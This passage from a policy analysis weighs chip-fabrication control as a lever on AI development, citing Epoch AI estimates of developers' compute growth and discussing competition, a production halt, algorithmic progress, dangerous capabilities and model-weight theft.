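Supporters of fab control can reply that the leading developers are using more compute, even though any given result requires less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic's spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Better algorithms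 let these companies build more capable models with the chips they have, but also make each additional chip more valuable.

The reply is right about competition between developers. Nearly 80 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had been added that year. If OpenAI then received no new capacity for a year while a rival of the same size quadrupled its own, OpenAI would end the year with a quarter of the rival's computing power. An international body that controlled new chips could therefore change which developer leads within a year or two.

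A general halt in production would take longer to affect the leaders. At the end of 2025, the five developers in Epoch AI's study (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6 million H100-equivalents, out of an estimated 16 million running worldwide. If the five had taken over all the other owners' chips, they could have expanded their computing power by a factor of about 2.6 without any new ones. If their computing power tripled each year, they would have used up that supply in ten to eleven months.

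A shortage of chips would probably also slow the discovery of better algorithms. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Fewer chips would mean fewer experiments, so control of fabs might indirectly slow the fall in compute needs. The size of this effect is uncertain, because developers would still have their existing chips and could serve fewer customers to keep their experiments going.

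The reply is weaker when the concern is a particular dangerous ability. A developer with 1 percent of the leader's computing power might reach the leader's present level in one to four years. The leader would have advanced further by then, and that lead might preserve a military advantage, but it would offer little protection against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

A follower could also steal the leader's model. *The Closing Window* notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It adds that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips could run on a cluster of only a few.
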